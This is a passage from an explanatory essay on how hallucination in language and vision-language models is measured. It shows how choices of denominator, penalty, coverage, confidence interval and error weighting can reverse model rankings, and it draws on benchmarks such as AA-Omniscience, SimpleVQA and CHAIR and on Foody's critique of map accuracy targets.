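*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a prominent text-only test, uses this last denominator. Models answer 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics from memory, and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong, partly right and declined answers. The test's publisher, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, still uses this definition. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), it gives GPT-6.2 Astra a hallucination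 rate of 59 percent, although only one model answered more questions correctly. That rate excludes the questions the model answered correctly, but a reader could easily take it as the share of all answers that are wrong. If the model had answered 60 percent of the questions correctly, for example, a rate of 59 percent would mean it answered 24 percent of them wrongly.

For the 100 questions in the table, model A is the better choice despite its 60 percent hallucination rate, because it gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than model B. The rate becomes relevant when the questions get harder. If both models received 100 photographs too blurred to interpret and kept guessing at their current rates, A would invent 60 answers and B 25. Jackson and colleagues also suggest that models with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate may suit systems that can pass a question to a search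 tool.

### The same reversal with images

The reversal also occurs in a published vision test. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVQA*, asked 18 vision-language models 2,025 short questions about images, and an automatic judge classed each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. These are the results for three of the models, with the last two columns calculated from the others:

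| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong per attempt | Wrong among questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini-2.0-flash** | 52.8% | 41.2% | 6.0% | 44% | 87% |
| **Doubao-vision-pro-128k** | 39.7% | 39.5% | 20.8% | 50% | 66% |
| **Doubao-vision-pro-32k** | 25.4% | 51.4% | 23.6% | 67% | 69% |

Gemini-2.0-flash beats Doubao-vision-pro-32k per question and per attempt but is far behind on the last measure. Gemini makes slightly more errors per question than the 128k version but fewer per attempt, so even the two more familiar rates can rank models differently.

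Two features of the test limit how well these figures measure hallucination. Many questions need outside knowledge, such as the birth year of a person in the picture, so a wrong answer may not contradict the image. Cheng and colleagues also dropped every question that four particular models all answered correctly. Doubao-vision-pro was one of the four and Gemini was not, so this probably made the test a little harder for Doubao.

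### How much should a wrong answer cost?

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) proposes a score that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a declined question and −p for a wrong answer. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above p ÷ (1 + p), which is 50 percent when p is 1 and 91 percent when p is 10.

AA-Omniscience sets p to 1 for its main score, which runs from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives enough figures for three models to recalculate the score with other penalties:

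| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score, p = 0 | Score, p = 1 | Score, p = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 65.3% | 17.3% | 50% | 65 | 48 | −108 |
| **Gemini 4 Carbon** | 58% | 4.6% | 11% | 58 | 54 | 12 |
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | 48% | 2.1% | 4% | 48 | 46 | 27 |

A different model ranks first under each penalty. When p is 1, Opus 5.5 scores higher than Argon despite giving about eight times as many wrong answers, but raising p to about 1.1 would put Argon ahead. Argon overtakes Carbon when p is about 4. These values are approximate because the published figures are rounded. They also assume that the models would answer the same way under a harsher penalty, but a model that knew about the penalty might decline to answer more often.

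With a penalty of 1, a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original 2025 results. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a future version could lower the penalty to 0.5. That would make declining too many questions look worse, but it would also reward more guessing.

### Questions that a model should decline

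Some vision tests include questions that can't be answered from the image, so declining is sometimes correct. MM-UPD, which *Dr. No* (2026) uses, pairs each answerable multiple-choice question with an unanswerable version in which, for example, the right option is missing or the question doesn't fit the image. Under its dual accuracy metric, a model gets credit only if it answers the answerable version correctly and declines the other. A model that always answers or always declines therefore scores zero.

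*Lost in Contrast* (2026) instead measures decision utility, the share of questions that a model either answers correctly or justifiably refuses. Wrong answers and unjustified refusals both earn nothing, so the score can't distinguish a dangerous model from an unhelpful one. Suppose that 30 of 100 questions are unanswerable. One model answers 60 of the other 70 correctly and 10 wrongly, refuses 10 of the unanswerable questions and invents answers to 20. A more cautious model answers 45 correctly, refuses the remaining 25 answerable questions, refuses 25 of the unanswerable ones and invents answers to 5. Both have a decision utility of 70 percent, but the first gave 30 wrong answers and the second gave 5. *Lost in Contrast* applies the measure to VizWiz, a collection of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, where this difference could matter a great deal.

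A tester can also compare error rates at different levels of caution, an approach that *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) traces to work on selective question answering. The tester makes the model decline whenever its confidence is below some threshold, and plots the error rate among attempted questions against the share attempted. This would settle the comparison between models A and B. If A declined more questions until it attempted only 55, as B does, it would give at most 12 wrong answers, for an error rate per attempt of at most 22 percent, compared with B's 27 percent.

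The choice of denominator also matters when answers differ in length. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) scored models both per response and per claim. Wordy models such as Gemini did worse per response, but the per-claim rates suggested that Gemini was not substantially more prone to hallucination than GPT. They therefore attribute the per-response gap largely to length. That is fair when judging how reliable each claim is, but someone who reads the whole answer still encounters the additional false claims.

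### Did the mitigation work?

Captions pose the same problem, because a model can avoid inventing objects by mentioning fewer of them. Suppose that 100 photographs show ten objects each, and that a developer tries two changes to a captioning model:

| | Present objects named | Invented objects | Captions with an invention | CHAIRi | CHAIRs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 800 | 100 | 50 | 11.1% | 50% | 80% |
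| **Stops early** | 400 | 20 | 18 | 4.8% | 18% | 40% |
| **Adds detail** | 900 | 90 | 60 | 9.1% | 60% | 90% |

Stopping captions early improves both CHAIR scores but lowers coverage (recall), because omissions triple from 200 to 600. The change prevents 80 hallucinated objects but adds 400 omissions, so it is worthwhile only if a hallucinated object is at least five times as bad as an omission.

The version that adds detail has a lower CHAIRi because its captions name fewer invented objects and more real ones, but a higher CHAIRs because the invented objects are spread over more captions. This version would be worse for an online shop that rejects any caption with an error, but better for someone searching a photo archive by object, because the index would list more real objects and fewer invented ones.

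AMBER measures coverage as well as hallucinations in captions, so it would show how much a model leaves out by stopping early. Coverage can also improve while hallucinations get worse, as Si and colleagues found with visual contrastive decoding.

Published results show that the two CHAIR scores can disagree in practice too. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Curing Semantic Drift*, compared ways of changing how a model chooses each word. Their own method, DLC, uses a separate image-text model to check the likeliest next words against the picture, and favours those that match it. ICD and SID are earlier methods, which they re-implemented. These are the results for InstructBLIP with two limits on caption length:

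| Method | CHAIRs, 64 tokens | CHAIRi, 64 tokens | CHAIRs, 512 tokens | CHAIRi, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary sampling** | 31.3% | 11.3% | 56.2% | 17.6% |
| **ICD** | 29.3% | 9.6% | 65.4% | 19.7% |
| **SID** | 27.7% | 9.1% | 58.9% | 16.8% |
| **DLC** | 25.4% | 8.4% | 51.8% | 15.2% |

With a 64-token limit, all three methods reduce hallucinations on both measures. With a 512-token limit, ICD makes both measures worse, while SID makes CHAIRs worse and CHAIRi better. A developer could therefore report ICD as a success or a failure by choosing the length limit. If each figure came from 500 captions, ICD's 9.2-point rise in CHAIRs would be well above sampling noise, but SID's 2.7-point rise would not.

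DLC lowers both scores at both limits for all three models in the study. This is stronger evidence than one favourable score, but DLC could also lower coverage. The most direct check is to compare methods at equal coverage, just as the test of models A and B compares them at an equal number of attempts.

Similarly, an accuracy gain alone doesn't show whether a model invents less or misses less. In *DreamRealm*, Cui, Chai and colleagues (2026) edited photographs so that a model's hallucinated answers became true, then trained the model to match each answer to the right picture. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on the HallusionBench test rose by 7.26 percentage points. The trained model had the best result on six of the study's seven measures, but an older method called RLAIF-V did slightly better on the seventh, ObjectHal.

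### Is the model good enough to use?

People often judge a model's safety by comparing its estimated hallucination rate with a limit, but the conclusion can reverse if they compare the upper end of the confidence interval instead. Suppose a hospital will accept a hallucination rate of up to 5 percent, and a model hallucinates in 15 of 400 test answers. The model passes on its estimated rate of 3.8 percent but fails on the upper end of the 95 percent Wilson interval, which is 6.1 percent. With 60 hallucinations in 1,600 answers, the estimate would be the same but the upper end would be 4.8 percent, so the model would pass both tests. Using the upper end makes more sense for a safety decision, because otherwise a developer could benefit from running a small test. Scoring the answers with an automatic judge adds uncertainty, which makes the upper-end test harder to pass.

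Map makers have often compared an accuracy estimate with a target without checking the estimate's confidence interval. *Harshness in image classification accuracy assessment* (Foody, 2008) uses one of Foody's own earlier maps as an example. He had accepted the map because its estimated accuracy of 89.5 percent exceeded the field's customary target of 85 percent. The lower bound of the 95 percent confidence interval is 85.5 percent, so the map just passes, but one more error in the test sample would have put that bound below 85 percent. At the 98 percent confidence level, the lower bound is 84.7 percent and the map fails.

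### Where the 85 percent target came from

Remote-sensing researchers have used the 85 percent target for global maps with 17 classes, for local maps of forest species and for maps of change. Many papers cite a 1976 report by Anderson and colleagues as the source of the target. Foody found that the 28-page report mentions the figure only twice.

Anderson and colleagues set their 85 percent accuracy target for mapping a few broad classes, such as forest and water, at scales of 1:250,000 or coarser. They chose that figure to match what people had achieved by interpreting aerial photographs for an agricultural census. They also wanted the individual classes to be about equally accurate, a condition that many later users dropped.

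Setting an accuracy target in advance makes it harder for map makers to decide afterwards that whatever they achieved was enough. Foody agrees that projects should set one, but he objects to using the same figure for every map. Detailed classes are harder to separate, and in part of a US national map accuracy fell by 21 percent when the assessment moved from broad to detailed classes. For a map with only a few, easily separated classes, 85 percent may be too low. Stehman and Foody later listed unjustified use of the 85 percent target among the field's bad practices, and asked map makers to choose measures and targets that suit the application.

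In one experiment, Foody took height data for a hilly part of north Wales and added errors small enough to satisfy a common US standard for topographic maps. He then sorted the heights into 10-metre bands and scored them as if they were land cover classes. Only 65.5 percent of 1,678 places fell in the right band, so a map that met the topographic standard would have failed the 85 percent target. Under this scoring, a height error of 1 metre counts as a complete miss if it moves a place into the next band. A hallucination benchmark does much the same when it penalises a model as heavily for calling a van a truck as for inventing a vehicle on an empty road.

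### When a missed object matters more

A low overall accuracy can also be good enough. Foody describes a study of how two tree species cluster in a mixed wood. The researchers could tolerate a map that missed half the trees of the two species, as long as no more than 5 percent of the trees it marked as those species were misidentified. Since the wood contained many other species, overall accuracy could have been as low as about 10 percent.

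In an emergency, missed objects usually matter more. Suppose two models search 1,000 satellite image tiles for collapsed buildings after an earthquake, and 50 of the tiles show one:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| **Collapsed buildings found** | 30 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| **Collapsed buildings missed** | 20 | 2 |
| **Collapsed buildings invented** | 19 of 950 tiles (2%) | 133 of 950 tiles (14%) |

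Model C would pass a safety rule that capped the false positive rate at 5 percent, and model D would fail it. But D finds 18 more collapsed buildings than C and raises 114 more false alarms, or about six for each additional building. If an analyst can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes by looking at a sharper image, D is better.

The answer changes again if nobody can check the alarms remotely and rescuers can reach only 49 sites on the first day. Model C flags exactly 49 tiles, which would lead rescuers to 30 collapsed buildings. Model D flags 181, and 49 picked at random from those would lead them to only about 13. The harm from a hallucination therefore depends on how people use the output, which the model's developer may not know. In medicine, an invented shadow on an X-ray does little harm if a second scan rules it out, but much more if it leads to surgery.

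Weighting errors by their seriousness can change which of two models appears safer. Stehman and Foody note that confusing two kinds of forest may matter less than confusing forest with buildings, and describe ways to weight map errors accordingly. Zhou, Song and colleagues give each test question a risk from 1 to 5, multiply the model's error on the question by that risk, and divide the total by the sum of the risks. Suppose a test has 90 questions with a risk of 1 and 10 with a risk of 5. The first model errs on 10 low-risk and 5 high-risk questions, and the second on 18 low-risk questions and 1 high-risk question. The first model has the lower unweighted error rate (15 percent versus 19 percent) but the higher weighted rate (25 percent versus 16 percent).

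The range of the weights also matters. If tiles with a collapsed building had a weight of 5 and all others a weight of 1, model C would still beat model D, with a weighted error total of 119 against 143. D does better only if a missed building counts more than about 6.3 times as much as a false alarm. Most people would put the ratio far higher, but a scale that stops at 5 doesn't allow that.

### Does a decision need a single number?

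There are good reasons to want a single number. A buyer has to choose one model, and a regulator has to approve or reject a product, but a table of five error rates doesn't settle either decision. Developers can also advertise whichever of the five looks best, which is harder if they all have to report the same headline score.

A single score must include a judgment about how bad each kind of error is, and readers seldom see that judgment. Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine evaluations in its Intelligence Index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10 percent of the index, and avoiding hallucinations on the same test makes up 5 percent. If the second component is 100 minus the hallucination rate, cutting that rate by 20 points raises the index as much as raising accuracy by 10 points. Those weights are public and may be reasonable for a measure of general ability, but a hospital that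 chose a model by its place in the index would accept them without considering whether they suit patients.

A decision needs a rule, but the rule can use more than one number. If one model gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as model A does, the buyer doesn't need to weight the two. Otherwise the buyer can calculate each model's expected cost from the counts of right, wrong and declined answers, if the benchmark reports them. The benchmark can also report where the ranking changes. A statement such as "Argon is better than Carbon if a wrong answer costs more than about four times what a right one is worth" is almost as short as a headline score and far more useful to a buyer who knows the cost of an error.

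For approval, separate limits on two error rates work as well as one limit on a combined score. The researchers studying tree species didn't need a combined score because a map was unsuitable if it missed more than half the trees or marked more than 5 percent wrongly, however well it did on the other measure.
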